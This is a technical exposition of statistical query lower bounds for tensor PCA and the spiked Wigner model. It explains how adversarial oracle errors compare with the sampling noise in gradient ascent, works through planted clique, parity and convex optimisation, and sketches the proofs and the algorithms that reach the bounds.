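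VSTAT accepts only functions with values between 0 and 1, but q_j is Gaussian and therefore unbounded. Dudeja and Hsu handle this with an earlier result by Feldman, which replaces each unbounded query with a number of bounded ones that grows logarithmically. The error is at most about 8 log n times the standard deviation of a sample average. At n = 10,000 that factor is 74, which would matter in practice, but it matters much less when comparing d with d² because it grows more slowly than any power of d.

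Ignoring constants and logarithms, the oracle returns each coordinate with an error of about 1/√n, so the error vector over all d coordinates has length up to √(d/n). With d = 1000 and n = 10,000, the error is 0.01 per coordinate and up to 0.32 in total. A gradient computed from n real samples has an error of about the same length, but in a random direction, whereas an adversary can choose the direction of the oracle's error.

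### From the lower bound to gradient descent

Statistical query lower bounds are often cited as limits on gradient descent. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient methods use the data only through averages.
2. Their success depends only on the size of the errors in those averages.
3. So a statistical query lower bound limits gradient methods.

Premise 1 clearly holds for gradient ascent in tensor PCA, because the method needs only T̄. The clearest case for premise 2 comes from Wang and colleagues, who based it on how researchers usually prove that an iterative method works. Such a proof first shows that, with high probability, all the relevant sample averages lie within some distance of their true means, and the rest of the proof uses only this fact. The same proof therefore gives the same guarantee for an oracle whose answers lie within that distance of the true means.

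This shows that small errors are sufficient for success, but premise 2 also requires them to be necessary. A method might succeed with larger errors than its standard proof allows if those errors are random. Wein points out that the lower bounds apply to the standard analysis of gradient descent and some convex programs, and do not rigorously imply that these methods fail. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, before applying such a bound to a training algorithm, one must also show that the oracle's answers are enough to reproduce the path the algorithm takes.

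Researchers nevertheless use the bounds as a proxy for the limits of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one sample or a small batch. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection "tenuous". SGD's gradient noise has mean zero, depends on the data, and changes in shape during training, whereas the oracle's errors can be adversarial or, at best, follow a distribution chosen for convenience in the proof.

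Whether gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm therefore depends on where its gradients come from. If an oracle supplies them, gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm by definition. If it computes them from real samples, the lower bound applies only when premise 2 holds. The spiked Wigner model is a good test of premise 2 because gradient ascent succeeds there with about d samples, while the lower bound is about d².

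### Why the inference was attractive

The class of statistical query algorithms looked very broad. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues listed local search, Markov chain Monte Carlo, k-means clustering, principal component analysis and standard convex optimisation among the methods that can be implemented with statistical queries. The only algorithm they knew of that provably cannot be implemented this way was Gaussian elimination over a finite field. The lower bounds also agreed with the best known algorithms on two prominent problems.

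One of these was planted clique. The ordinary version provides a single graph, with no independent samples to query, so Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues used a version with two groups of vertices. Each sample is a list of d zeros and ones that records which of the d vertices in one group are connected to a new vertex in the other. With probability s/d, the list has ones at s hidden positions and fair coin flips elsewhere. Otherwise, all its entries are fair coin flips.

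A hidden position is therefore one with probability 1/2 + s/(2d), compared with 1/2 elsewhere. An algorithm can find the hidden set by estimating the frequency of ones at each position with error below s/(2d), which takes about d²/s² samples. When s is smaller than √d by some power of d, no statistical query algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can find the set with far fewer samples.

The corresponding graph problem has d samples, and d²/s² equals d when s = √d. The bound therefore puts the limit at hidden groups of about √d vertices (100 when d = 10,000), which is also where the best known polynomial-time algorithms stop working. Below this size, an algorithm can still ask, for every set of about log d positions, how often all of them contain ones. This takes d^(O(log d)) queries, in line with the superpolynomial running time of the best known algorithm, and the lower bound shows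 that a query count of this form is necessary.

The other problem was sparse principal component analysis, where the data have extra variance β in a hidden direction with only s non-zero entries. With about d samples and s below √d, an exhaustive search needs β of about √(s/d), while the known polynomial-time methods need about s/√d. For d = 10,000 and s = 25, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.25. Wang and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms with polynomially many queries fail in the gap between the two thresholds. Earlier evidence for this gap depended on the assumption that planted clique is hard.

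In both problems, statistical query algorithms can match the best known fast methods but provably cannot beat them, so the bounds seemed to describe what fast algorithms in general can do.

### Convex optimisation

There is also a large class of problems for which adversarial errors add essentially nothing to the sample size needed. Stochastic convex optimisation means minimising F(x), the average of a random convex function, over a convex set. *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala, 2015) showed that several standard gradient methods have statistical query versions whose required accuracy per query, expressed as an effective sample size, matches the number of samples known to suffice for the ordinary methods.

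Convexity makes this possible. If x* is the minimiser, then

F(x) − F(x*) ≤ ⟨∇F(x), x − x*⟩.

An error of length ε in the gradient, in any direction, changes the right-hand side by at most ε‖x − x*‖. In a set of diameter R, the errors from all steps together add at most about εR to the final value of F. Adversarial errors can't increase this value much more than random noise of the same size, so premise 2 is reasonable here. The likelihood objective of tensor PCA is not convex, so we can't rely on this inequality for it.

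The result also required a better way to query a vector than one coordinate at a time. If the gradient from each sample has length at most 1, an average over n samples has an error of length about 1/√n. Querying each coordinate separately gives an error of 1/√n in each, or up to √(d/n) in total in dimension d. For an error of 0.1 in dimension 1000, separate queries need an effective sample size of about 100,000, compared with 100 real samples for the average.

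Most of the loss comes from the range each query has to cover, because a vector of length 1 may have all its weight in one coordinate. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala instead used Kashin's representation, which Lyubarskii and Vershynin had introduced. It describes a vector by about 2d coefficients, each at most a constant times 1/√d in size. The queries then cover a range smaller by a factor of √d, and their errors shrink by the same factor, so the total error is again about 1/√n. Tensor PCA has no such loss to repair, because the noise already affects all coordinates about equally and a gradient from n real samples also has an error of length √(d/n).

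The equality concerns the accuracy of each answer, and the number of real samples needed may be higher. A gradient method chooses its queries based on earlier answers, and reusing the same data for such queries can make the averages less reliable. Increasing the number of samples by a factor logarithmic in the dimension is enough to answer all the queries, but the paper leaves open whether this extra factor is necessary.

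### Parity learning, the classic exception

Parity learning is the standard example of a problem that is easy with samples and hard with statistical queries. Each example is a random string of d bits, labeled by whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd or even. The learner must find those positions.

Every labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, one for each position. Slightly more than d examples almost always determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in polynomial time.

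Statistical queries are nearly useless for this. If the label is written as ±1, the true mean of any query depends on the hidden set only through the correlation between the label and some function of the bits with values between −1 and 1. Reyzin notes that any two of the 2^d possible parity functions are uncorrelated. The squares of one function's correlations with all of them therefore sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of these correlations exceed τ in absolute value. The oracle may return the same number for all other hidden sets, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

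This exception may be a special case, because Gaussian elimination relies on exact algebra and fails when even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Barzilai and Shamir note that ordinary neural networks trained with SGD also do badly on parities. This is consistent with the statistical query bound.

In principle, the exception extends to gradient methods. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon built an artificial neural network on which SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues then worked out how this ability depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradients (*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, 2021).

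If the batch size b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, because the rounding is fine enough for the network to extract individual examples from a batch average. If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, because the rounding error hides the sampling error. With ρ = 0.001 and d = 1000, these thresholds are 125 and about 7 million examples per batch. Between them, the power of SGD is not fully known. Full-batch gradient descent behaves similarly, with the number of training examples in place of b. So a method that uses the data only through averages can still learn whatever an algorithm that sees individual samples can, if the averages are precise enough.

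These networks are highly artificial and provide little evidence about gradient methods in ordinary use. Tensor PCA, planted XOR problems and matrix mean estimation are harder to dismiss, because the algorithms that outperform statistical queries on these problems are efficient and tolerate noise.

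## How many samples do statistical query algorithms need for tensor PCA?

In the matrix case, statistical query algorithms need about d samples to detect the signal and about d² to estimate it. For tensors of higher order, the number of samples also depends on how symmetric the signal is. Dudeja and Hsu found the power of d in this number for every order and every degree of symmetry.

### The oddness parameter and the thresholds

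In general, the signal is a product of k unit vectors, some of which may be the same. Let o, the oddness parameter, be the number of distinct vectors that appear an odd number of times. For example, v₀ ⊗ v₀ has o = 0 because v₀ appears twice, while v₀ ⊗ v₀ ⊗ v₀ has o = 1 because v₀ appears three times. The product v₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ v₂ also has o = 1, because only v₂ appears an odd number of times. If all k vectors differ, o = k. The oddness parameter can be 0 only when k is even.

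The lower bounds hold for any fixed order k, any fixed L and any fixed ε > 0, once d is large enough. For every statistical query algorithm that makes at most d^L queries to VSTAT(n), there are hidden vectors and a permitted oracle for which the algorithm fails

- at testing, if o = 0 and n ≤ d^(k/2 − ε);
- at estimation, if o = 0 and n ≤ d^((k+2)/2 − ε);
- at both tasks, if o ≥ 1 and n ≤ d^((k+o)/2 − ε).

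These exponents are the best possible, because Dudeja and Hsu also gave statistical query algorithms that make polynomially many queries and succeed once n exceeds the same powers of d by logarithmic factors.

| Order k | Signal | o | Testing with statistical queries | Estimation with statistical queries | Best known polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | v₀ ⊗ v₀ | 0 | d | d² | d |
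| 2 | v₁ ⊗ v₂ | 2 | d² | d² | d |
| 3 | v₀ ⊗ v₀ ⊗ v₀ | 1 | d² | d² | d^(3/2) |
| 3 | v₁ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ v₃ | 3 | d³ | d³ | d^(3/2) |
| 4 | v₀ ⊗ v₀ ⊗ v₀ ⊗ v₀ | 0 | d² | d³ | d² |
| 4 | v₁ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ v₃ ⊗ v₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d⁴ | d² |

For d = 1000 and k = 3, the best known polynomial-time methods need about 31,600 tensors, whether or not the signal is symmetric. Statistical query algorithms need about a million for a symmetric signal and about a billion for a fully asymmetric one.

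The threshold for a fully asymmetric signal is d^k samples, which is also the number at which the noise in each entry of the averaged tensor shrinks to the size of the signal there. An algorithm could reach this threshold by estimating all d^k entries separately, without using the fact that the signal has rank one. Using that fact therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples a statistical query algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors. For symmetric signals, it does reduce the number when k is at least 3, but by less than it does for methods that work on real samples.

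Asymmetry also raises the lower bound for algorithms that read real samples repeatedly but have limited memory. For these algorithms, Dudeja and Hsu's later paper proved lower bounds on the product of the number of samples, the number of passes over the data and the number of bits of memory. When each sample contains a signal of norm about 1, the bound is d^k for a fully asymmetric signal and d^((k+1)/2), with the exponent rounded up to a whole number, for a symmetric one. These are the same powers of d as in the estimation column of the table. But the bound applies to a product, so an algorithm can satisfy it with few samples if it uses enough memory or passes.

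### The matrix case by hand

Suppose every entry of v₀ is 1/√d or −1/√d. The signal matrix v₀v₀ᵀ then has entries 1/d and −1/d, and finding v₀ means finding the signs of its entries, up to flipping all of them at once.

The simplest query is for the mean of a single entry T(i, j). This mean is ±1/d and the entry's variance is 1, so the oracle's answer may be off by about 1/√n, ignoring the logarithmic factor for unbounded queries. If n is below d², the permitted error is larger than the mean, so the oracle may answer 0 for every pair i ≠ j. The algorithm then learns nothing about the signs, even if it queries every such pair.

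With d = 1000 and n = 10,000, each entry's mean is 0.001 in absolute value and the permitted error is 0.01, so the oracle can return zero for all one million entries, which gives no information about v₀. Averages over 10,000 sampled matrices are no more accurate entry by entry, but their errors are random, and the leading eigenvector of the averaged matrix has a squared overlap of 0.95 with v₀.

A query can also combine many entries. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, detects the signal here as it does with real samples. Its mean is 1 with the signal and 0 without it, and its variance is d, so the oracle's error is at most about √(d/n). For d = 1000 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.32. The oracle's answer is then at least 0.68 with the signal and at most 0.32 without it, so one query is enough to tell whether the signal is present.

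However, the trace has the same mean for every v₀. Summing only some of the diagonal entries doesn't help either, since each has mean 1/d whatever the signs are. Only the off-diagonal entries contain information about the signs, and a weighted sum of them has a large mean only if the weights match the signs of v₀v₀ᵀ. Choosing such weights would require already knowing much of the answer.

This leaves a range of sample sizes, from about d to about d², in which a statistical query algorithm can detect a signal but cannot recover it. The same gap, a factor of d in the number of samples, appears for every even order when o = 0. For an asymmetric matrix v₁v₂ᵀ, detection and recovery have the same threshold. The mean of its trace is the overlap of v₁ and v₂, which is typically about 1/√d and can have either sign, so the trace reveals the signal only at about d² samples.

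### An earlier case of the same mismatch

The proof method comes from work on a different problem, where statistical query bounds also exceeded the number of samples actually needed. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) studies random logical formulas built around a hidden assignment of true and false to d variables. Each sample is a clause that lists k variables or their negations. The probability of a clause depends on which of its k items are true under the hidden assignment.

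The difficulty depends on a number r between 1 and k, the size of the smallest group of positions in a clause for which the number of true items is odd more often than even, or the reverse. If r = 1, individual positions are biased towards true or false, and the problem is comparatively easy. If r = 3, all single positions and all pairs behave like fair coin flips.

An algorithm that reads the clauses directly can find the assignment from about d^(r/2) of them, up to a logarithmic factor. Statistical query algorithms with polynomially many queries need an effective sample size of about d^r. Feldman and colleagues found this gap surprising, though not unprecedented, since statistical query versions of other algorithms also need polynomially more samples.

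They partly explained it with a stronger oracle. Each call draws one fresh clause and returns the value of a chosen function that can take L different values, while the ordinary oracle allows only two. They proved that the number of calls times L must be at least about d^r. For even r, their algorithm reaches this limit with about d^(r/2) calls and L equal to d^(r/2). Statistical query algorithms therefore need more samples for this problem in large part because they may learn so little from each one.

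Older proofs of statistical query bounds rely on correlations between pairs of candidate distributions. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala found that these correlations give a bound of at most d^(r/2) here. They raised the bound to d^r by directly measuring how well a single query can separate many candidates from a reference distribution. Dudeja and Hsu adapted this approach to tensors, so their bounds are stronger than the bound near d^(k/2) that Brennan and colleagues derived from correlations.

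### How much a single query can rule out

The proof of the lower bound needs only hidden vectors of the form v₀ = x/√d, where x is a list of d random signs. If an algorithm fails for most of these, it fails in general.

Take a query q with values between 0 and 1. Let p₀ be its mean under pure noise, p(x) its mean when the signal is built from x, and

Δ(x) = p(x) − p₀

the shift in the mean that the signal causes. We can assume that p₀ is at most 1/2, since otherwise we can replace q by 1 − q. A short calculation with the VSTAT error then shows that the oracle may answer p₀, as if there were no signal, whenever

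|Δ(x)| ≤ √(p₀/(3n)).

The query rules out x if the shift is larger than this. Suppose that no query rules out more than a fraction η of all sign vectors, and that the oracle answers p₀ whenever it is allowed to. As long as the algorithm sees only these default answers, its next query does not depend on x. After B queries it has ruled out at most a fraction Bη of the sign vectors. For the others, it has received the same answers it would get under pure noise, so it cannot tell the signal from pure noise. An algorithm that detects the signal for most x therefore needs on the order of 1/η queries.

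What remains is to bound η, which is a question about the size of Δ(x) when x is random. In the matrix case the main part of the shift is easy to write down. Let a_ij be the mean of q(W)W(i, j) when W is pure noise, which measures how strongly the query depends on entry (i, j). Since the signal adds x_i x_j/d to that entry,

Δ(x) ≈ (1/d) Σ_i a_ii + (1/d) Σ_{i<j} (a_ij + a_ji) x_i x_j.

The squares of all the a_ij sum to at most the mean of q², which is at most p₀ because q lies between 0 and 1.

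The first sum comes from the diagonal and does not involve x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it contributes at most √(p₀/d). This is below the tolerance √(p₀/(3n)) when n < d/3, so even the trace does not help at such sample sizes.

The second sum depends on the signs. Over random x, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is at most √(2p₀)/d, which is below the tolerance when n is less than d²/6. The two sums therefore give both thresholds of the matrix case. The factor p₀ drops out of both comparisons, so queries about rare events have no advantage.

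### Bounding the tail with hypercontractivity

The theorem needs more than a small standard deviation. With n = d^(2−ε), Chebyshev's inequality implies that the second sum exceeds the tolerance for at most a fraction 6n/d² = 6d^(−ε) of the sign vectors. This bound implies only that the algorithm must make about d^ε queries, far fewer than the d queries of one gradient step.

Hypercontractivity gives a much better bound. It limits how heavy the tails of a low-degree polynomial in random signs can be. For the quadratic sum above, and any t ≥ 2,

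(mean of |sum|^t)^(1/t) ≤ (t − 1) × (standard deviation of the sum).

Applying Markov's inequality to the t-th power, we find that the sum exceeds the tolerance for at most a fraction

((t − 1)√(6n)/d)^t

of the sign vectors. With n = d^(2−ε), this equals a constant that depends on t, multiplied by d^(−εt/2). For any fixed L we can choose t larger than 2L/ε, and for large d the fraction then falls below d^(−L). So no fixed power of d is enough queries.

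For example, one possible query is the average of uᵀTu for a chosen unit vector u. If u has overlap m with v₀, the mean is m² and the variance is 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the query rules out the hidden vectors whose overlap with u is larger than n^(−1/4). With d = 1000 and n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.1, and about one random vector in six hundred exceeds it.

An algorithm can easily make a few hundred queries, but the fraction of vectors that the query rules out shrinks very quickly as d grows. With a million dimensions and a hundred million samples, which is again n = d^(4/3), the query rules out vectors with an overlap above 0.01, ten times the typical overlap of 0.001. Only about one vector in 10²² or 10²³ has an overlap that large. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows with d, but it gives no useful number for d = 1000.

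If n increases to d² instead, n^(−1/4) equals 1/√d, the typical overlap, and the query rules out a constant fraction of all hidden vectors. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala described a similar sudden change in planted satisfiability, which they called "paring" because many candidates can then be discarded.

### Higher orders and Poisson counts

The signal also affects averages of products of several entries, and for k ≥ 3 the signs combine in more complicated ways. Interpreting the coefficients probabilistically lets us handle all these terms together.

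If S is the signal tensor, the density of a sample with the signal, divided by the density of pure noise, is exp(⟨S, W⟩ − 1/2). One can expand this ratio in Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian variables that powers play in an ordinary Taylor series. Each term belongs to a list of tensor positions, in which position I appears c_I times, and its coefficient is the product over all positions of

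S(I)^(c_I) / √(c_I!).

Every entry of S is d^(−k/2) or −d^(−k/2), so the squared coefficient is the product of d^(−k·c_I)/c_I! over all positions I and does not depend on the signs. Apart from a factor of e, this is the probability of the counts c_I if they are independent Poisson variables with mean d^(−k). There are d^k positions, so one can also generate the counts by drawing a total N from the Poisson distribution with mean 1 and then choosing N positions at random.

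Each chosen position contributes k indices, and each index contributes one sign. A sign that appears twice cancels, since (−1)² = 1² = 1. What survives is the product of the signs at those coordinates that occur an odd number of times. Call this set of coordinates R. In Δ(x), all terms with the same R add up to a single coefficient in front of the product of the signs in R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this coefficient is at most

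e · p₀ · P(R),

where P(R) is the probability that N is at least 1 and that exactly the coordinates in R occur an odd number of times. Moreover, different sets R have to share the same p₀, because the corresponding parts of the query are orthogonal. The largest P(R) therefore determines how much any query can learn.

To compute P(R), start with a single random position in a symmetric tensor, which consists of k random indices. Suppose R has r coordinates. Then r of the indices must hit these coordinates, which costs a factor of 1/d each. The other k − r indices must cancel in pairs, and each pair costs another factor of 1/d, since the second index has to equal the first. Together this gives

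P(R) ≈ d^(−r) · d^(−(k−r)/2) = d^(−(k+r)/2),

up to a constant. For matrices, the empty set has probability about 1/d (the two indices are equal), and a given pair of coordinates has probability about 2/d². These are the two sums from before.

When the signal contains several different hidden vectors, signs can cancel only within the same vector. Each vector that appears an odd number of times leaves at least one sign uncancelled, so r is at least o, the number of such vectors. The most likely sets have r = o and probability about d^(−(k+o)/2), and inverting this gives the threshold d^((k+o)/2). When two positions are drawn, all signs can cancel even if o is positive, but this has probability about d^(−k), which is no larger than d^(−(k+o)/2) because o is at most k.

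Hypercontractivity also applies to these longer sums. A product of r signs can have heavier tails as r grows, but P(R) falls by a factor of √d with each additional sign, which outweighs the heavier tails when t is fixed. This gives the testing bound in all cases, including d^(k/2) for o = 0, where the empty set has the highest probability.

### A different reference distribution for estimation

For o = 0, the empty set contributes a constant to Δ(x), the generalised trace. This constant indicates that a signal is present but is the same for every x. Once n exceeds d^(k/2), it prevents the oracle from answering as if there were only noise.

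In the estimation problem, the algorithm knows from the start that there is a signal, so the oracle's answers can reveal its presence. The proof therefore changes the default answer from the mean under pure noise to the average of p(x) over all sign vectors x. This makes the reference distribution a mixture in which v₀ is random. The constant term cancels in the difference between p(x) and this average. The most likely remaining sets have two coordinates and probability about d^(−(k+2)/2), so the threshold rises to d^((k+2)/2). The estimates above still apply because a single sample from the mixture has almost the same distribution as pure noise.

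After polynomially many queries, most sign vectors are still consistent with all the answers, and the algorithm must return the same estimate for all of them. If two signal tensors both lie within distance 1/4 of that estimate, they lie within 1/2 of each other, so the overlap m of their hidden vectors satisfies m^k ≥ 7/8. For matrices (k = 2), this means |m| ≥ 0.935. The share of sign vectors that overlap this much with a given one shrinks exponentially with d, so the estimate is wrong for nearly all of the remaining candidates.

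### Algorithms that reach the bounds

The matching algorithms first use traces to cancel as many signs as possible, and then estimate what is left entry by entry.

When o = 0, one query is enough for testing. It pairs up all slots that contain the same vector and sums the tensor entries whose indices are equal within each pair. This sum has mean 1 if there is a signal and 0 if there is none. It includes d^(k/2) noise entries, so its variance is d^(k/2) and the oracle's error is at most about √(d^(k/2)/n). The test works once n is a large enough multiple of d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors.

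For estimation with o = 0, the algorithm leaves one pair of slots out of the sum. This is the partial trace that also works on real samples, and it produces a noisy copy of v₀v₀ᵀ in which each entry has noise of variance d^((k−2)/2). A statistical query algorithm asks for each of the d² entries in turn. The errors are at most about √(d^((k−2)/2)/n) per entry, so the whole error matrix has norm at most

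√(d² · d^((k−2)/2)/n) = √(d^((k+2)/2)/n).

If n is well above d^((k+2)/2), this is much smaller than 1, the norm of the signal matrix. The leading eigenvector of the estimated matrix is then close to v₀.

When k = 4 and d = 1000, each entry of the matrix after the partial trace has noise of variance 1000, and the signal entries are ±0.001. At n = d³, or a billion tensors, the permitted error per entry is also 0.001, so an adversary can choose errors equal to −v₀v₀ᵀ and cancel the signal. With a hundred billion tensors, the error per entry is at most 0.0001 and the error matrix has norm at most 0.1, which is too small to hide the signal.

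A million real tensors are enough for a squared overlap of 0.5 in the same example. The difference comes from how errors combine. If the entries of a d × d matrix are independent random errors of size δ, the errors are spread over many directions, and the largest singular value is about 2δ√d. An adversary who chooses the signs of the errors can line them all up with one direction and produce a singular value of δd. Offsetting this increase of about √d requires errors smaller by the same factor, which takes d times as many samples. For even k and o = 0, this factor of d accounts for the whole difference between the two sample requirements.

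When o is positive, the algorithm pairs up as many slots as it can, which leaves a tensor of order o in which each odd vector appears once. Each entry has noise of variance d^((k−o)/2). Over d^o entries, the total error has norm at most √(d^((k+o)/2)/n), which again gives the threshold in the theorem. For k = 3 and a symmetric signal, this tensor is a vector equal to v₀ plus an error of length up to d/√n, so an adversary can cancel v₀ if n is below d².

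Sampling noise in that vector is just as long, but it points in a random direction, so it obscures v₀ without cancelling it. The two-stage method for real samples therefore still works with about d^(3/2) samples, a factor of √d fewer. A fully asymmetric signal has nothing to pair up, so the algorithm has to query all d^k entries of the original tensor.

Recovering signals such as v₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ v₂ takes one more step, because the partial trace over the first two slots removes v₁. After estimating v₂, the algorithm can insert the estimate into the third slot, which leaves a noisy copy of v₁v₁ᵀ whose entries it can query as in the matrix case. This step takes about d² samples, as does the first.

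### How much weight the bound deserves

Dudeja and Hsu regard the statistical query prediction that the matrix problem needs d² samples as incorrect and too pessimistic. They point out in the published abstract that statistical query algorithms need strictly more samples than some polynomial-time estimators, such as the spectral method of Montanari and Richard.

The theorem implies that statistical query algorithms fail throughout the conjectured hard phase, and researchers still cite it for this. In October 2026 Das and Schramm listed it among the lower bounds that support the conjecture, alongside those for sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials. But statistical query algorithms also fail well above d^(k/2), where fast methods are known to work, so their failure below d^(k/2) is only weak evidence about what happens there. The evidence is better for testing with o = 0, because there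 the statistical query threshold matches that of the best known algorithms.

The bound is also informative about robustness. In their later paper, Dudeja and Hsu argue that lower bounds for algorithms with practically desirable properties would matter even if other efficient algorithms existed. They give tolerance of deviations from the assumed model and low memory use as examples. If every robust algorithm failed in a hard phase, the remaining ones would be of limited use. Dudeja and Hsu connect this with a hypothesis by Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager that computationally easy problems stay solvable under such constraints, while the solutions of hard problems are brittle.

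The spiked Wigner model is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis if robustness means tolerating adversarial query errors. When n is between d and d², the problem is easy, yet no algorithm with polynomially many queries solves it against every permitted oracle. These adversarial errors are much harsher than the sampling errors an algorithm meets in practice. Dudeja and Hsu attribute the discrepancy to the saddle of the likelihood objective at zero overlap, where gradient ascent starts and where the direction of a small error matters most.

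## Why does gradient ascent leave the saddle with fewer samples than the bound demands?

In the matrix case, gradient ascent starts at a point where the slope towards v₀ is very small. Sampling noise in the gradient points in a random direction, so it hardly changes the component along v₀, but an adversary can aim an error of the same length against that component and cancel it. Gradient ascent on real samples therefore escapes its starting point once n is well above d, while an adversarial oracle can hold it there until n reaches about d².

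### The saddle at zero overlap

Without noise, the objective for k = 2 is m², the squared overlap. Its gradient along the sphere is 2m(v₀ − mx), which has length 2|m|√(1 − m²). This is zero at v₀ and −v₀, where the objective reaches its maximum of 1, and on the whole equator, where m = 0. Moving from the equator towards v₀ by a small angle t raises the overlap to sin t and the objective to sin² t, or about t². The objective therefore curves upwards in this direction and is flat in the d − 2 directions along the equator.

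A random start lies very close to the equator. For d = 1000, its overlap with v₀ is typically 0.032 and the slope there is 0.063, compared with a maximum slope of 1 halfway between the equator and v₀.

Strictly speaking, the points of the equator are minima of m², but optimisation researchers tend to group them with saddles because an algorithm that maximises the objective has to leave both. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) makes no distinction between the two for this reason. The difference doesn't matter here because, in both cases, the first derivative is zero but the second derivative reveals a direction of improvement.

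With noise, the objective is xᵀAx, where A = (T̄ + T̄ᵀ)/2 = v₀v₀ᵀ + Z is the averaged, symmetrised matrix. Its critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of A. When n is well above d, the leading eigenvector is close to v₀, and the other d − 1 are nearly perpendicular to v₀, so they lie near the equator of the noiseless problem. All of these except the one with the smallest eigenvalue are now true saddles.

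The same saddle appears if we drop the constraint that x has norm 1 and minimise

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − A‖².

Chi and colleagues work out the derivatives. The gradient is (xxᵀ − A)x and the matrix of second derivatives is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − A. At the origin the gradient is zero and the second derivative is −A. Without noise, A = v₀v₀ᵀ and the loss simplifies to

f(x) = ¼(‖x‖⁴ − 2⟨x, v₀⟩² + 1),

which falls as x moves from the origin along v₀ and rises as x moves in any perpendicular direction. The only other critical points are v₀ and −v₀, where the loss is zero.

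One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces x by

(I + ηA)x − η‖x‖²x.

If x is short, the last term is negligible, and the step multiplies x by I + ηA. Repeating it stretches x most along the leading eigenvector of A, as in power iteration. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes the motion near the origin as a continuous version of power iteration, and points out that x must line up with the leading eigenvector while it is still short. Starting closer to the origin gives x more time to line up before it grows too long.

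Suppose d = 1000, n = 100,000 and η = 0.2. Each step multiplies the component of x along the leading eigenvector by about 1.20 and every other component by at most 1.03. After 37 steps, the leading component is about twenty times as long as all the others together, and x is about 28 times as long as at the start, so a starting length of 0.01 is small enough.

*Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) gives the general form of this estimate. From a sufficiently small random start, the signal part of x reaches a fixed size in a number of steps of order log d, while the rest stays negligible. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) finds the same first phase in a harder problem, where the algorithm has access to only a few linear measurements of the matrix.

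### The first gradient

The gradient of xᵀAx is 2Ax. Half of it, at a random starting point x with overlap m, is

Ax = m·v₀ + g,  where g = Zx.

The first term is the signal and has length |m|, about 1/√d. The second is noise. Each of its d coordinates has size about 1/√n, so its total length is about √(d/n). (Averaging T̄ with its transpose makes the noise smaller by a further factor of √2, which we can ignore here.)

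With d = 1000 and n = 100,000, the signal has length 0.032 and the noise has length 0.1, about three times as long, so the gradient mostly points in a useless direction. But only the component of the noise along v₀ can weaken the signal. Since g is equally likely to point in any direction, this component is a single Gaussian of size 1/√n, or about 0.003. Along v₀, the signal is ten times as large as the noise.

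Dudeja and Hsu explain the difference between the two sample sizes by comparing random and adversarial errors in the gradient. Along v₀, the signal of 1/√d exceeds random noise of 1/√n once n is well above d. If an oracle supplies the gradient, the error has about the same total length as the random noise, √(d/n), but an adversary may choose its direction. An error pointing directly against v₀ cancels the signal whenever √(d/n) is at least 1/√d, which holds up to n = d².

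The table gives the sizes for d = 1000.

| Samples n | Signal along v₀ | Random noise along v₀ | Largest adversarial error along v₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

The oracle answers one coordinate at a time, so the adversary must do this within the error permitted on each answer. Suppose every entry of v₀ is ±1/√d, as in the proof of the lower bound. The signal in each coordinate of Ax is then m/√d in absolute value, which is 0.001 for a typical start. With n = 100,000 the permitted error is about 0.003, so the oracle may return zero for every coordinate.

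An algorithm could also split each coordinate into several queries with values between 0 and 1, as VSTAT requires, but this doesn't help. The signal shifts the mean of the full coordinate query q_j by about 0.0014 standard deviations. It shifts the mean of any bounded function of q_j by at most about 0.0014 of that function's own standard deviation, while VSTAT's answer may be off by 0.0032 standard deviations.

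Cancelling the signal takes only a third of the permitted error, which leaves the adversary enough to add random-looking numbers that have no component along v₀. The algorithm would then see what looks like an ordinary noisy gradient instead of a suspicious run of exact zeros.

The adversary depends on v₀ being spread over many coordinates. If v₀ had a single non-zero entry, the whole signal of 0.032 would appear in one coordinate, where the oracle may err by only 0.003. The lower bound still holds, because an algorithm has to succeed for every v₀.

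### From the first step to full overlap

Power iteration replaces x by Ax and rescales it to norm 1. It is gradient ascent with very large steps, and smaller steps lead to the same place more slowly. With a signal of 0.032 and noise of length 0.1 at a right angle to it, the new overlap is

0.032/√(0.032² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.30.

The first step raises the overlap almost tenfold, even though most of the gradient is noise. At the second step, the signal has length 0.30 and the noise still has length about 0.1, so the overlap rises to 0.95. A third step brings it to 0.99.

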